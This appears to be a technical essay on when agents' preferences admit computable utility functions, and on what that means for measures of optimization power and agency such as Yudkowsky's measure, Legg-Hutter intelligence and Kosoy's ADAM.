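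3. If the agent prefers R to Q and Q to P, then some mixture of P and R is worse than Q, and some other mixture of them is better than Q.

The third condition rules out gambles that are infinitely better than others. An agent violates this condition if it compares gambles first by the probability of survival and considers the expected money only when those probabilities are equal. A program can decide every such comparison if all the probabilities and amounts of money are fractions, but the agent has no utility function of this kind.

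By the theorem, preferences meet the three conditions exactly when some utility function on outcomes represents them. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, verified existence and uniqueness in the proof checker Lean.

A proof that a utility function exists need not provide a way to compute it. The usual proof assigns utility 0 to some gamble R and utility 1 to a better gamble S. For any gamble Q between them, there is exactly one probability α at which the agent is indifferent between Q and a gamble that gives S with probability α and R otherwise. This α is the utility of Q. But Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, points out that the proof establishes only that α exists. A program could not find α by testing one value after another, because it has no general way to confirm indifference.

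For some agents, no method can compute a utility function. Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to the worst of three outcomes, 1 to the best, and Ω, Chaitin's uncomputable number, to the middle one. The agent meets all three conditions, but every utility function that represents its preferences puts the middle outcome a fraction Ω of the way from the worst to the best, so none is computable. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023) also finds the classical theorem non-constructive, and proves a constructive version for a narrower domain of preferences.

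### Computable continuous preferences

Lopez-Wild's theorem, published in *Synthese* in 2025, adds an assumption about how the agent's preferences can be computed. The assumption uses simple gambles, which have fractions as probabilities and finitely many possible outcomes, all from a fixed list. If the outcomes are histories, the list could contain all the eventually periodic ones. A preference is *computable continuous* if it is continuous and, for each simple gamble, one program lists everything strictly better and another lists everything strictly worse.

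The programs list regions of gambles, because there are uncountably many gambles and they cannot be listed one at a time. Each region contains all gambles within some distance of a simple one. A program can confirm that a gamble is strictly better once it finds a listed region containing that gamble.

The definition therefore requires strict preference to be semi-decidable, but not decidable. If two gambles tie, neither list ever settles the matter.

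Both lists are necessary. In the example with Ω, a program can confirm that the middle outcome is better than a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. It does this by approximating Ω from below until the approximation exceeds q. The program has no general way to confirm that the middle outcome is worse than such a gamble. With only the first list, an observer could show only that the utility is lower semicomputable.

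Lopez-Wild proves that if a computable continuous preference meets the second and third conditions, it has a computable utility function. The proof also gives a method for computing the function from the agent's comparisons.

### A worked calibration

Suppose an agent's utility for a history is the sum of the history's rewards, each 0 or 1, with the reward at step t weighted by 2^-t. An observer doesn't know this utility function but can confirm the agent's strict preferences. The observer assigns utility 0 to the history 000... and utility 1 to the history 111... . The q-mixture, a gamble that gives 111... with probability q and 000... otherwise, then has utility q.

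The observer wants to know the utility of 1000..., which is 1/2. Comparing this history with the 1/2-mixture would never finish, because the two tie. The observer instead divides the range of possible utilities into thirds and tests in parallel whether the history is better than the mixture at the lower mark and whether it is worse than the mixture at the upper mark. At least one of these is true, so at least one test finishes, and the observer can then discard a third of the range.

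| Round | Tests | First test to finish | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better than 1/3? Worse than 2/3? | Better than 1/3 | 0.333 to 1 |
| 2 | Better than 5/9? Worse than 7/9? | Worse than 7/9 | 0.333 to 0.778 |
| 3 | Better than 13/27? Worse than 17/27? | Worse than 17/27 | 0.333 to 0.630 |
| 4 | Better than 35/81? Worse than 43/81? | Better than 35/81 | 0.432 to 0.630 |

In the second round, only one test can finish. In the other rounds, both statements are true, so either test could finish first, and the table shows one possible outcome. After 12 rounds, the range has width (2/3)^12, or about 0.008. Which test finishes first affects the intermediate ranges, but they always converge to 1/2.

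If an outcome is better than both reference points, the observer can mix it with the worse one. Suppose 000... has utility 0 and 1000... has utility 1, so 111... has utility 2. To test whether the utility of 111... exceeds 3/2, the observer offers 111... with probability 2/3 and 000... otherwise. The agent prefers this gamble to 1000... because its expected utility is 4/3. If an outcome is worse than both, the observer mixes it with the better one.

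The same method works for more complicated gambles, such as those that result from a policy, because the lists of better and worse gambles include them too.

People in an experiment usually pick something even when indifferent. If they always pick a best option, the observer can halve the range with each choice, and seven choices narrow it to 1/128 of its original width. Even after a tie, the true utility is within the range or at its edge. If the agent can compare options only to within a margin ε, the utility may lie up to ε outside the final range.

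### Changing the scale

Lopez-Wild also proves that if u and u* are computable utility functions for the same preferences over gambles, then u* = a × u + b for some computable numbers a > 0 and b. Given two simple gambles R and S that the agent does not rank equally, one can compute a as (u*(R) − u*(S)) / (u(R) − u(S)).

The same preferences also have uncomputable utility functions. For example, multiplying a discounted sum by Ω makes it uncomputable without changing the agent's preferences. An uncomputable utility function therefore doesn't rule out a program that can confirm the preferences, because rescaling the function may make it computable.

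If an agent is indifferent between all gambles, there is no pair R and S to start from, and a program cannot recognise such an agent. With a finite alphabet, the program can still compute a utility function. It gives every history utility 0 while it searches for a strict preference. If it finds one at step t, it scales all utilities to lie between −2^-t and 2^-t, so a late discovery changes them very little.

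### From the utility back to the preferences

Conversely, Lopez-Wild proves that if the space of outcomes is *computably compact*, a computable utility function gives rise to a computable continuous preference that meets the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. A space is computably compact if, whenever an infinite list of regions covers it, a program can find a number n such that the first n regions cover it.

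Infinite histories over a finite alphabet form such a space. Each region contains the histories that start with certain prefixes, so a program can read the list of regions and keep checking whether every string of some length starts with one of the prefixes found so far. If the regions cover all histories, this check eventually succeeds by König's lemma. Therefore, a computable utility function represents an agent's preferences over gambles on these histories exactly when the preferences are computably continuous and meet the conditions.

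Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the result holds without computable compactness. Computing expected utilities requires a bound on the utility, and the proof uses compactness only to obtain that bound. But every bounded utility has some whole number as a bound, so the same argument works for every bounded computable utility, even if nobody knows the number. An unbounded utility cannot meet the conditions for all gambles, because some gamble would have an infinite or undefined expected utility.

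Without compactness, there may be no general method for finding the two listing programs. Suppose the first percept is a whole number n, and a history has utility 1 if n = 0. For n ≥ 1, its utility is 2^t if a program M halts at some step t ≤ n, and 0 otherwise. This utility function is computable and, for each M, bounded. Suppose a gamble gives each n ≥ 1 with probability 2^-n. Its expected utility is 2^t × 2^-(t−1) = 2 if M halts at step t, and 0 if M never halts. Getting n = 0 for certain is therefore strictly better than the gamble exactly when M never halts, and no program can confirm this for every M that never halts.

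### Preferences without gambles

When an observer knows only how an agent ranks the outcomes themselves, the utility function records only their order. Any increasing transformation of it represents the ranking equally well.

Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, study a consumer who ranks bundles of goods whose quantities are computable real numbers. They call a preference computable if a program can confirm that one bundle is strictly better than another whenever that is true. They prove that every such preference has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function gives such a preference. They do not need to assume continuity, because it follows from computability.

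Gérard Debreu's classical construction gives numbers to a countable set of bundles and takes limits, but it uses indifference, which a program cannot generally confirm. Richter and Wong avoid this as follows:

1. List bundles with fractions as quantities, no two of which tie, so that some listed bundle lies strictly between any two bundles that the consumer ranks differently.
2. Give the listed bundles fractions between 0 and 1 in the same order.
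3. To find the utility of a bundle x, search for listed bundles that are better than x and others that are worse. If a better one has the number 0.52 and a worse one 0.49, x's utility is between them. Continue until the range is small enough.

This works because bundles can change gradually, so there is always a bundle of intermediate rank, whereas a ranking of histories can have gaps. For example, if only the first action matters, there may be no history ranked between those that start with action 1 and those that start with action 2.

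With a finite alphabet, a program can deal with the gaps. Suppose it has confirmed that every history with prefix g is better than every history with prefix h. It then searches for a length at which it can divide all prefixes into two groups, so that every history in the lower group is worse than every history starting with g, and every history in the upper group is better than every history starting with h. Compactness guarantees that such a division exists. By repeatedly subdividing in the same way, the program builds a computable function that is 0 on histories starting with h, 1 on those starting with g, and never higher for a worse history. The sum of these functions over all confirmed pairs of prefixes, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, is a computable utility function.

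### Computable preferences with no computable utility

Debreu's theorem guarantees that every continuous preference over ordinary bundles of goods has a continuous utility function. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem on the existence of a utility function* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) shows that results of this kind can fail when everything must be computable. "Recursive" is an older word for computable.

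With an infinite alphabet, we can construct a ranking of histories for which a program can confirm every strict preference but no program computes a utility function. We ignore actions, let percepts be whole numbers, and number all programs that might compute a utility function. A history with a larger first percept is always better. We use the histories that start with e to ensure that program e fails to compute a utility function for the ranking. We call the history e, 1, 0, 0, 0, ... *top* and the history e, 0, 0, 0, 0, ... *bottom*.

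1. Run program e on both until its approximations show that top has the higher utility. Let s be the number of steps this takes (at least 2). The program has then read at most s symbols of each history.
2. Rank the history e, 2, s, 0, 0, ... strictly between top and bottom, and call it *middle*.
3. Run program e on middle until its approximations place middle's utility either above the range it gave for bottom or below the range it gave for top. Let i be the number of steps.
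4. If middle is above bottom's range, take the histories that copy bottom for s symbols and continue with i, and rank them between middle and top. Program e gives them the same low range as bottom, so it ranks them wrongly. If middle is below top's range, do the reverse with copies of top.

Histories that continue differently after e, 2, s tie with middle. All other histories that start with e tie with top if their second percept is 1, and with bottom otherwise. Every program either ranks some pair wrongly or fails to complete these steps and so doesn't compute a utility for this ranking. A program can still confirm every strict preference, because the histories contain the numbers s and i, which it can check by running program e for that many steps.

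This cannot happen if the agent also has a computable, continuous preference over gambles that meets the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Gambles then fill every gap between outcomes, and the observer can use them as a scale for measuring utility.

Douglas Bridges approached the subject through constructive mathematics, in which a proof that something exists must show how to construct it. He began this work in *Preference and utility* (1982), and *The constructive theory of preference relations on a locally compact space II* (1994) continues it. The later paper describes a problem that hardly arises in the classical theory, which is to calculate the distance from one option to the set of options at least as good as another.

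A small example shows why this is hard. Suppose the options are the points from 0 to 3, and the utility has two peaks, of height 1 at point 3 and height 1 − x at point 1. Let x be positive if a program M halts and 0 otherwise. If M never halts, the nearest option to 0 that is at least as good as point 3 is point 1, at distance 1. If M halts, the nearest such option is point 3, at distance 3. A program can approximate the utility for every M, but no program can approximate this distance for every M, because that would reveal whether M halts.

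### Choices from sets of options

Economists often observe what a consumer buys at given prices and income, rather than how the consumer compares pairs of bundles. A purchase reveals that the consumer prefers the chosen bundle to every other affordable one. The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that these revealed preferences never form a cycle.

Richter and Wong prove that this axiom guarantees a computable utility function that explains every purchase if there are finitely many observations and the consumer spends all their income in each. They show that the guarantee fails for infinitely many observations, using a demand function due to Hurwicz and Richter that is computable and satisfies the axiom. It reveals that some bundle x is better than y, and that y is better than each bundle in a sequence that approaches x. Any utility function that explained these choices would have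 to drop suddenly next to x, so it could not be computable.

Lewis (1981), in *Recursive Rational Choice*, reached a negative result by requiring more of the program. Kramer had shown in 1974 that no finite automaton can pick the best option from every finite set of options when there are infinitely many options in all. Lewis extended the question to Turing machines and to bundles with computable real quantities. He concluded that no program can carry out a non-trivial rational choice function across an infinite sequence of different sets, even if the options, the sets and the preferences all have computable descriptions.

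This is consistent with Richter and Wong's theorem, because computing a utility and carrying out a choice function are different tasks. Lewis's program must decide exactly which code numbers stand for chosen options, but a computable real has infinitely many codes, and a program cannot in general recognise them all. A choice function that returns all the best options must also detect ties, because it returns both of two options exactly when they are equally good. An agent that only needs one option within a margin of the best avoids both problems.

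### Recovering beliefs as well

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent knows the probabilities in its gambles. When a gamble depends on an election or a stock price, an observer may have to infer the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both from preferences, but Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* leaves a computable version to future work.

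In that paper, Lopez-Wild concludes that a program can compute the agent's probabilities under some standard assumptions and three others. The paper assumes that the agent can judge which of two events is more likely, that a program can confirm every strict judgement of this kind about simple events, and that any event with positive probability contains a less likely event that also has positive probability. The program divides all possibilities into many equally likely pieces and finds how many of them together are about as likely as a given event. If there are 1,024 pieces and the event is more likely than 341 of them but less likely than 342, its probability is between 0.3330 and 0.3340. The event can tie with at most one number of pieces, so the program can run all the comparisons in parallel and stop when at most one is unfinished.

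One step in the proof assumes that a program can recognise when two events are equally likely, which is not possible in general. But the step also works with pieces that are only nearly equally likely. The program can search for a division in which any group of pieces is less likely than any group with one more piece, and it can confirm this because every comparison is strict.

A computable version of Savage's theorem would also need an extra assumption. Savage's axioms allow probabilities that are only finitely additive, meaning they add up correctly for finitely many separate events but may not for an infinite list of them. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild proves that no such probability is computable on the spaces probability theory normally uses. A preference that satisfies Savage's axioms may therefore correspond only to uncomputable beliefs. The paper on qualitative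 probability rules out probabilities that are only finitely additive by assuming that if every event in a growing sequence is at most as likely as an event B, then so is the event that at least one of them occurs.

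## What this means for definitions of optimization and agenthood

Some researchers use utility functions to define how strongly a process optimizes, or whether a system is an agent. Most of these definitions require finding alternatives that do at least as well as the system. Because this includes ties, the definitions rely on a comparison that a program cannot always make.

### Optimization power

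In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures an optimization process by how small a target it hits. The definition needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a probability measure that describes what would happen without optimization. If s is the probability, under this measure, of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, the optimization power is −log₂ s bits. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. When there are finitely many equally likely outcomes, s can be found by counting. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second-best outcome out of eight, which scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

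The same definition works for histories. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, the reward at step t has weight 2^-t, and without optimization a fair coin flip determines each reward. The rewards are then the binary digits of the utility, so the utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The history 1111000... has utility 15/16. A random history is at least as good with probability 1/16, so the score is 4 bits.

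A program can find this score by reading the history. The first ten rewards place the utility between 15/16 and 15/16 + 1/1024. The share of histories at least as good is therefore between 63/1024 and 64/1024, and the score is between 4 and 4.023 bits. The history 1110111... ties with 1111000..., but the tie does not affect the score because a single history has probability 0.

For any computable utility and computable measure, a program can approximate the score from below:

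1. It searches for prefixes whose continuations are all worse than the actual history. It can confirm each of these by a strict comparison.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the prefixes it has found, counting overlapping ones only once. The total approaches the probability of a worse outcome from below.
3. It subtracts the total from 1. This gives an upper bound on s, and therefore a lower bound on the score.

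If ties with the actual history have probability 0, the program can also search for prefixes whose continuations are all better. Their total probability approaches s from below, so the program has bounds on both sides and can compute the score to any precision, unless almost nothing matches the actual history. In that case, as with 111... in the coin example, the score is infinite, and the program's lower bound rises by one bit with every reward it reads.

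When ties have positive probability, an algorithm may be unable to compute the upper bound on the score. Suppose only the first percept matters, and it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Histories that start with 0 are worth 1/2, and histories that start with 1 are worth 1/2 + x, where x is again 2^-t if a program M halts at step t and 0 if M never halts. An outcome that starts with 1 scores 1 bit if M halts, because half of all histories are at least as good, and 0 bits if M never halts, because all histories tie. An algorithm that could approximate the score to within 0.4 bits for every M would solve the halting problem.

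The size of the jump does not depend on how much the histories differ in value. If M halts at step 100, the better histories are better by less than 10^-30, but the outcome still scores a full bit. If only one history in 1,024 were worth 1/2 + x, the score would jump from 0 to 10 bits.

An observer can avoid this by softening the count with a margin ε. A history counts fully if it is at least as good as the actual one, not at all if it is worse by ε or more, and in proportion between the two. The softened share is the expected value of a computable function, so a program can compute it. The resulting score is never higher than Yudkowsky's. With a margin of 0.01, the score would be almost 0 in the example where M halts at step 100, which seems a fair description of such a small advantage.

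Yudkowsky extends the measure from outcomes to plans by asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is compared with that of other plans. The same limits apply, because expected utilities under computable beliefs are computable numbers that may tie. He concedes that one cannot calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and presents it as a standard for judging rougher methods. His concession concerns the amount of computation required, but ties would be a problem even with unlimited computing time.

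One commenter on the post doubted that the share of better outcomes is the right evidence for an optimizer. If every possible optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer. The commenter would instead compare the probability of the actual outcome with and without an optimizer. When both hypotheses are computable, a program can approximate the two probabilities for any observed prefix without ranking any outcomes. The remaining difficulty is that a hypothesis about the optimizer, such as "it always takes the best action", may not give computable predictions.

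### The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score an agent by its performance across all computable environments. An environment whose shortest program has K bits gets weight 2^-K, and the score is the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards. Kosoy (2023) explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that this score is essentially the agent's expected utility under the universal prior, and that AIXI has the highest score.

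Comparing two agents' scores is therefore the same as comparing two policies under the universal prior. A program generally cannot confirm which score is higher without a halting oracle.

Allowing a margin of error does not make the comparison computable. We can show this by adapting the prior from Leike and Hutter's Theorem 17, which gives weight 1/2 to a special environment and weight 1/8 to an ordinary universal mixture. Suppose an agent in the special environment can either take a safe option, which gives a total reward of 1/2, or spell out a number n, which gives 1 if program n halts and 0 otherwise. Let agent A spell out n and agent B take the safe option. The special environment puts A ahead by 1/4 if program n halts and behind by 1/4 if it doesn't. The mixture can change this by at most 1/8, so the scores always differ by at least 1/8. A program that could tell, for every n, which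 score is higher whenever they differ by more than 0.1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

The ranking of agents also depends on the universal machine. Kosoy points out that changing the machine changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity only by a bounded amount, while no useful bound exists for Legg-Hutter scores. With some machines, the highest-scoring agent repeats a single action forever, because the prior gives so much weight to environments that punish every other action. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses the common reply that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. This reply is weaker for Legg-Hutter scores than for prediction, because the score averages over environments before any data have arrived.

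Hibbard (2008) shows that the measure needs a constraint on the universal machine to be unbiased, and adapts it to finite-state machines. If there are finitely many finite-state environments and all the weights and rewards are fractions, a finite-state agent's score over a fixed number of steps is also a fraction, so a program can compare agents exactly. But Hibbard also proves a No Free Lunch result for the finite version. In theorems of this type, all agents do equally well on average when every environment counts equally. Exact comparisons would then all be ties, so one still has to choose the weights on some other basis.

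### Kosoy's measure of agency

The Legg-Hutter measure also assumes that everyone knows what the agent is trying to maximize, since the reward is part of what it observes. Kosoy wants to find out which systems are agents without assuming this. The algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM, searches for the utility function and prior that best explain a policy as an attempt to maximize something. For a policy π, it is

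g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

Here U is a computable utility function, M is a universal machine, which determines a universal prior, and K is Kolmogorov complexity. The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility, according to U and M, is at least as high as π's.

The first term is the length of the shortest program that maximizes the utility U at least as well as π. The second is the length of the shortest joint description of U and the machine M. If the first length is 500 bits and the second is 120 bits, π scores 380 bits under this interpretation. g(π) is the highest score π gets under any interpretation.

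With U and M fixed, the first term closely resembles Yudkowsky's measure, with policies in place of outcomes. Each policy π′ has weight 2^-K(π′), so the total weight of the policies that do at least as well as π depends mostly on the shortest program for any of them. Kosoy also lists variants of ADAM that use a universal prior over policies, and leaves open whether they agree with the original up to small terms.

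Kosoy lists four properties:

- AIXI has an infinite score. No program computes a policy as good as AIXI's, so the minimum is over an empty set.
- A computable policy scores at most its own complexity, up to a constant, because π is always one of the policies that do at least as well as π. The score can therefore be read as the number of bits in π's description that contribute to its agency.
- Some computable policies have scores as high as one likes.
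- Changing the universal machine used to measure complexity changes the score by at most a constant.

The third property holds because no computable policy is optimal under the universal prior. For any n, only finitely many policies have programs of up to n bits, so they all fall short of the optimum by at least some fixed amount. Some other computable policy comes closer, and any program that does as well has more than n bits.

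Kosoy considers only computable utilities, which are always continuous. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposed a discontinuous one as a counterexample, but withdrew it because it was uncomputable for the same reason as the button utility.

To calculate g(π), we have to decide whether a rival does at least as well as π. If we fix M and have a program for π, only finitely many utilities matter, because the penalty rules out any that are much more complex than π. For each of those utilities, only finitely many rivals are short enough to matter. With one halting oracle, a program can approximate the expected utilities and confirm that a rival does worse, but it cannot always confirm a tie. With two oracles, it can settle each of these comparisons and check which programs compute a policy or a utility, so it can calculate g(π) exactly.

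### Utilities that reward whatever the agent does

A well-known objection to definitions of this type is that every policy maximizes something. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, discusses a robot that only twitches, which one can always describe as maximizing a utility that rewards exactly those twitches. Kosoy mentions that Armstrong and Mindermann used similar reasoning to argue that nobody can infer a utility function from behaviour alone.

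The simplest such utility is 1 if the agent follows π forever and 0 otherwise. It isn't computable, because no finite prefix of a history can rule out a later deviation. If π is computable, we can fix this by giving a history the value 1 − 2^-t if the agent first deviates from π at step t, and 1 if it never does. This utility is computable, and the agent reaches the maximum only by always following π. So requiring utilities to be computable doesn't answer the objection.

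The complexity penalty addresses this. A program for π is easy to convert into a program for this utility, and vice versa, so the two have nearly the same complexity. If π takes 500 bits to describe, so does the utility, up to a constant. The first term in ADAM is at most 500 bits, because π matches its own performance, so subtracting the utility's complexity leaves almost nothing.

Any way of compressing a policy also compresses the contrived utility that rewards it, so the policy can't be much more complex than that utility, and the score is near 0. Other utilities may be far simpler than any policy that pursues them well, and a policy gets a high score only if one of these simpler utilities fits it.

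Yudkowsky raised the same problem in 2008. If 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence? For an optimizer with that preference, the sequence scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answered that describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of events. Naming a typical sequence of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits, so describing a mind that wanted it doesn't make the total any shorter.

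High complexity alone does not make a policy agentic either. A policy chosen by coin flips almost certainly has a long description, but Kosoy conjectures that such a policy very rarely has a high agency score.

### Gurkenglas's proposal

Gurkenglas's remark that programs cannot compare real-valued utilities began as a comment on ADAM. Kosoy had asked how agentic a finite-state machine can be. Describing an n-state machine takes on the order of n log n bits, so its score cannot grow faster than that, but nobody knew whether scores come close to this limit.

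Gurkenglas proposed a rival that tries all machines up to some size and imitates the one that performs best. If the size limit is at least n, this rival does at least as well as any n-state machine. Its program only has to specify the limit, and it can be short even when the limit is enormous, because the length of the shortest program that prints a number of at least n grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. If the rival worked, scores would hardly grow with the number of states.

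But to pick the best machine, the rival has to compare real numbers. Gurkenglas therefore suggested that a utility should come with a program that ranks any two histories. The first of Kosoy's two objections was that a program cannot calculate the machines' performance anyway, because performance depends on the universal prior. A program could approximate it by storing some bits of Chaitin's constant, but those bits would add to the program's complexity.

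The second objection is that, by the bounded-horizon theorem, any such utility depends only on what happens up to some step N. An optimal policy then needs only a finite table of actions. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of ten steps, the table has 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 entries, each containing one of the two actions. Under such a utility, no policy can score more than about 1,023 bits, so even AIXI's score is finite.

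Kosoy concluded that ADAM would be bounded and doubted that this version would be useful. The argument shows that each utility of this kind limits the score, but the limit grows with the horizon. Since ADAM takes the maximum over all utilities, showing that a single limit covers them all would require a further argument.

Gurkenglas accepted the first objection and admitted overlooking a rival that searches through every policy, but still thought undecidable ties looked like a bug. As described earlier, Kosoy answered this complaint by pointing to comparison within a margin.

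### What a margin does to agency scores

Kosoy's defence works for an agent that has to choose between two histories, because the agent loses at most the margin. The defence does not apply to ADAM, where a margin would remove the high scores.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rival only has to come within ε of π's expected utility. As Wyeth and Hutter proved, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below. We can use this to construct a simple rival for every policy:

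1. Write a program that contains the shortest description of U and M, and a fraction q that is below the best attainable value by less than ε. Storing q takes about log₂(1/ε) bits.
2. The program estimates the values of more and more policies from below, until it confirms that one of them is worth more than q.
3. It then follows that policy.

The rival is within ε of the best policy, so it does at least as well as π to within ε. Its complexity is at most K(U, M) + log₂(1/ε), plus a small overhead. Subtracting the penalty K(U, M) leaves a score of at most log₂(1/ε) plus the overhead. If ε is one millionth, no policy, including AIXI, could score more than about 20 bits plus the overhead, whatever its utility and prior.

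High scores in ADAM thus depend on extremely small differences. If a policy scores well over 100 bits, there is a much simpler policy that does worse by less than 2^-100. The score measures how hard it is to match the policy exactly, and gives little information about how much better the policy does.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* made a related argument, using some heuristic steps. General optimization algorithms have short descriptions, so a computable approximation to AIXI could optimize strongly and still have a low score. It needs a fixed program, a description of the utility, and a number that sets how long it may calculate, and that number can be huge and still have a short description. Similarly, a short program can play perfect chess by following the rules and searching every possible line of play. Perfect play is therefore not complex in Kolmogorov's sense, even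 though the program would take impossibly long to run.

Kosoy agreed and expects the unbounded version of ADAM to be only a toy model. A more realistic version would penalize a policy for its computing time and memory as well as its program length. The time penalty would be logarithmic, so searching through all strings of n bits would add about the same penalty as storing n bits. The exhaustive chess program would then receive a very large penalty, and a program that plays well without searching everything could get a high score.

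In the bounded version, finite-state machines define both policies and utilities. If the environment is also a fixed finite-state machine and all the numbers are fractions, a program can compare any two policies exactly, as in the finite models described earlier. It can also list all policies below a given cost, because the cost limits how long each program may run. The score is then computable in principle, although the search would take far too long.

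### Does a policy determine its utility?

One might hope to recover the utility function of a highly agentic policy. Kosoy wants this partly so that an AI could learn a person's values from their behaviour. The obvious method is to fix the prior and find the utility functions that give the policy its highest score, or close to it. The answer might be stable for a policy with a very high score, but Kosoy expects the answer for a rock to depend on arbitrary details of the method, since there is no natural way to assign a rock a utility function.

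Kosoy conjectured a precise version for the extreme case. Suppose the same policy is AIXI for two computable utilities U and V. Then every history should have a prefix such that U = αV + β, with α > 0, on all histories that begin with that prefix. Near any history, the two utilities should differ only in their zero and unit, though α and β may change from one history to another.

The commenter Frank_R raised two doubts. The first was that squaring a utility between 0 and 1 leaves the best histories unchanged. Kosoy replied that squaring changes expected utilities, and so can change which policy is best. The second, more serious doubt was that a Go program's strategy should stay the same if the program values some strange position at −1.01 instead of −1 and never reaches it.

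Kosoy agreed that the conjecture is false as stated. Suppose the policy never starts with a particular action, and let V equal U except on histories that begin with that action, where V is 0. Utilities here are never negative, so this change doesn't make the unused action more attractive, and the policy is still optimal. But V is constant on those histories and U generally isn't, so no choice of α and β makes U and V match.

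Kosoy suggested several repairs. One could let utilities depend only on percepts, compare the two utilities only on histories that the policy can produce, or require the policy to be optimal even after actions that it would not have taken. Another commenter then found a counterexample to the first repair. Let k be the number of times a green light appears before the first red one, and compare the utilities 1 − 2^-k and 1 − 3^-k:

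| Green lights before the first red | 1 − 2^-k | 1 − 3^-k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 8/9 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 26/27 |
| No red light ever | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the prior assigns probability 3/4 to an environment where action 1 produces green and action 2 produces red. Always taking action 1 is then best under both utilities. But the gap between each value and 1 shrinks by half at each step in one column and by two thirds in the other, so no single α works near the all-green history.

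The two utilities rank some gambles differently. For example, an agent might choose between exactly two green lights for certain and an even chance of one green light or green forever. The first utility assigns 3/4 to both options, while the second assigns 8/9 to the certain option and 5/6 to the gamble. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an observer who could offer the agent every gamble could tell the utilities apart. But a policy shows only how the agent chooses among the gambles that its prior and available actions present.

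The policy in this counterexample is very simple, so its agency score is small. The commenter suspected that the conjecture also fails for policies with an infinite score, but had no concrete example. A corrected version of the conjecture may still be true.

### Measures based on prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given utility. Their predictions come from maximum entropy policies, which are as random as possible for a given level of expected utility. In a single decision, such a policy gives better actions a higher probability, and a parameter determines how strongly it favours them. The score is how much the policy with the best-predicting parameter value improves on predicting every action with equal probability. The measure applies to a known utility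 or a whole class of utilities, and the paper gives algorithms for computing it in causal models and Markov decision processes.

Ties remain a problem because the parameter can be arbitrarily large, even though the predicted probabilities change gradually with the values of the actions. Suppose a system always takes action 2, which is worth 1/2 + x, when it could take action 1, which is worth 1/2. If x is positive, however small, raising the parameter far enough makes the model predict action 2 almost with certainty, and the score is 1 bit. If x is 0, the model gives both actions equal probability whatever the parameter, and the score is 0. Yudkowsky's measure has the same jump, and a program can again approximate the score from below by trying larger and larger parameters. Setting an upper limit on the parameter would make the score computable. If all the data are fractions, a program can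 detect the tie, so no limit is needed.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes work by Orseau and colleagues (2018) as the most closely related to its own. They calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than "just a device", using a universal prior over utility functions. They model an agent as taking the best action except for a small chance of acting at random. The model's predictions therefore depend on exactly which action is best, and they change abruptly wherever actions tie for best.

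### Definitions without a utility

*A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* is a newer proposal that needs no utility comparison. It classifies systems by how much the way they transform inputs changes over time. The lowest of its three levels contains reactive systems, which have no memory and map each input directly to an output. Systems at the next level have internal states that serve as memory. The classification provides only a necessary condition for agency, so a system can meet it without being an agent.

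An observer testing whether a deterministic system has memory faces a similar limit, although this one doesn't involve ties in utility. The system must have memory if it gives two different outputs to the same input, but if it has always given the same output so far, it may still change later. A program can therefore confirm from behaviour alone that the system has memory, but not that it has none. Given a complete description of a finite-state machine, a program can decide whether the machine has memory.

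A common account in biology and philosophy requires an agent to have a boundary, to be the source of its own actions, to have a goal, and to adapt its outputs to that goal. By this account even a thermostat may qualify, depending on how one defines its boundary and goal. If the goal were to heat the room exactly when the temperature is below 20 degrees, the thermostat would have to compare a real number with 20, which no device can always do. Actual thermostats turn the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, and leave it unchanged in between.
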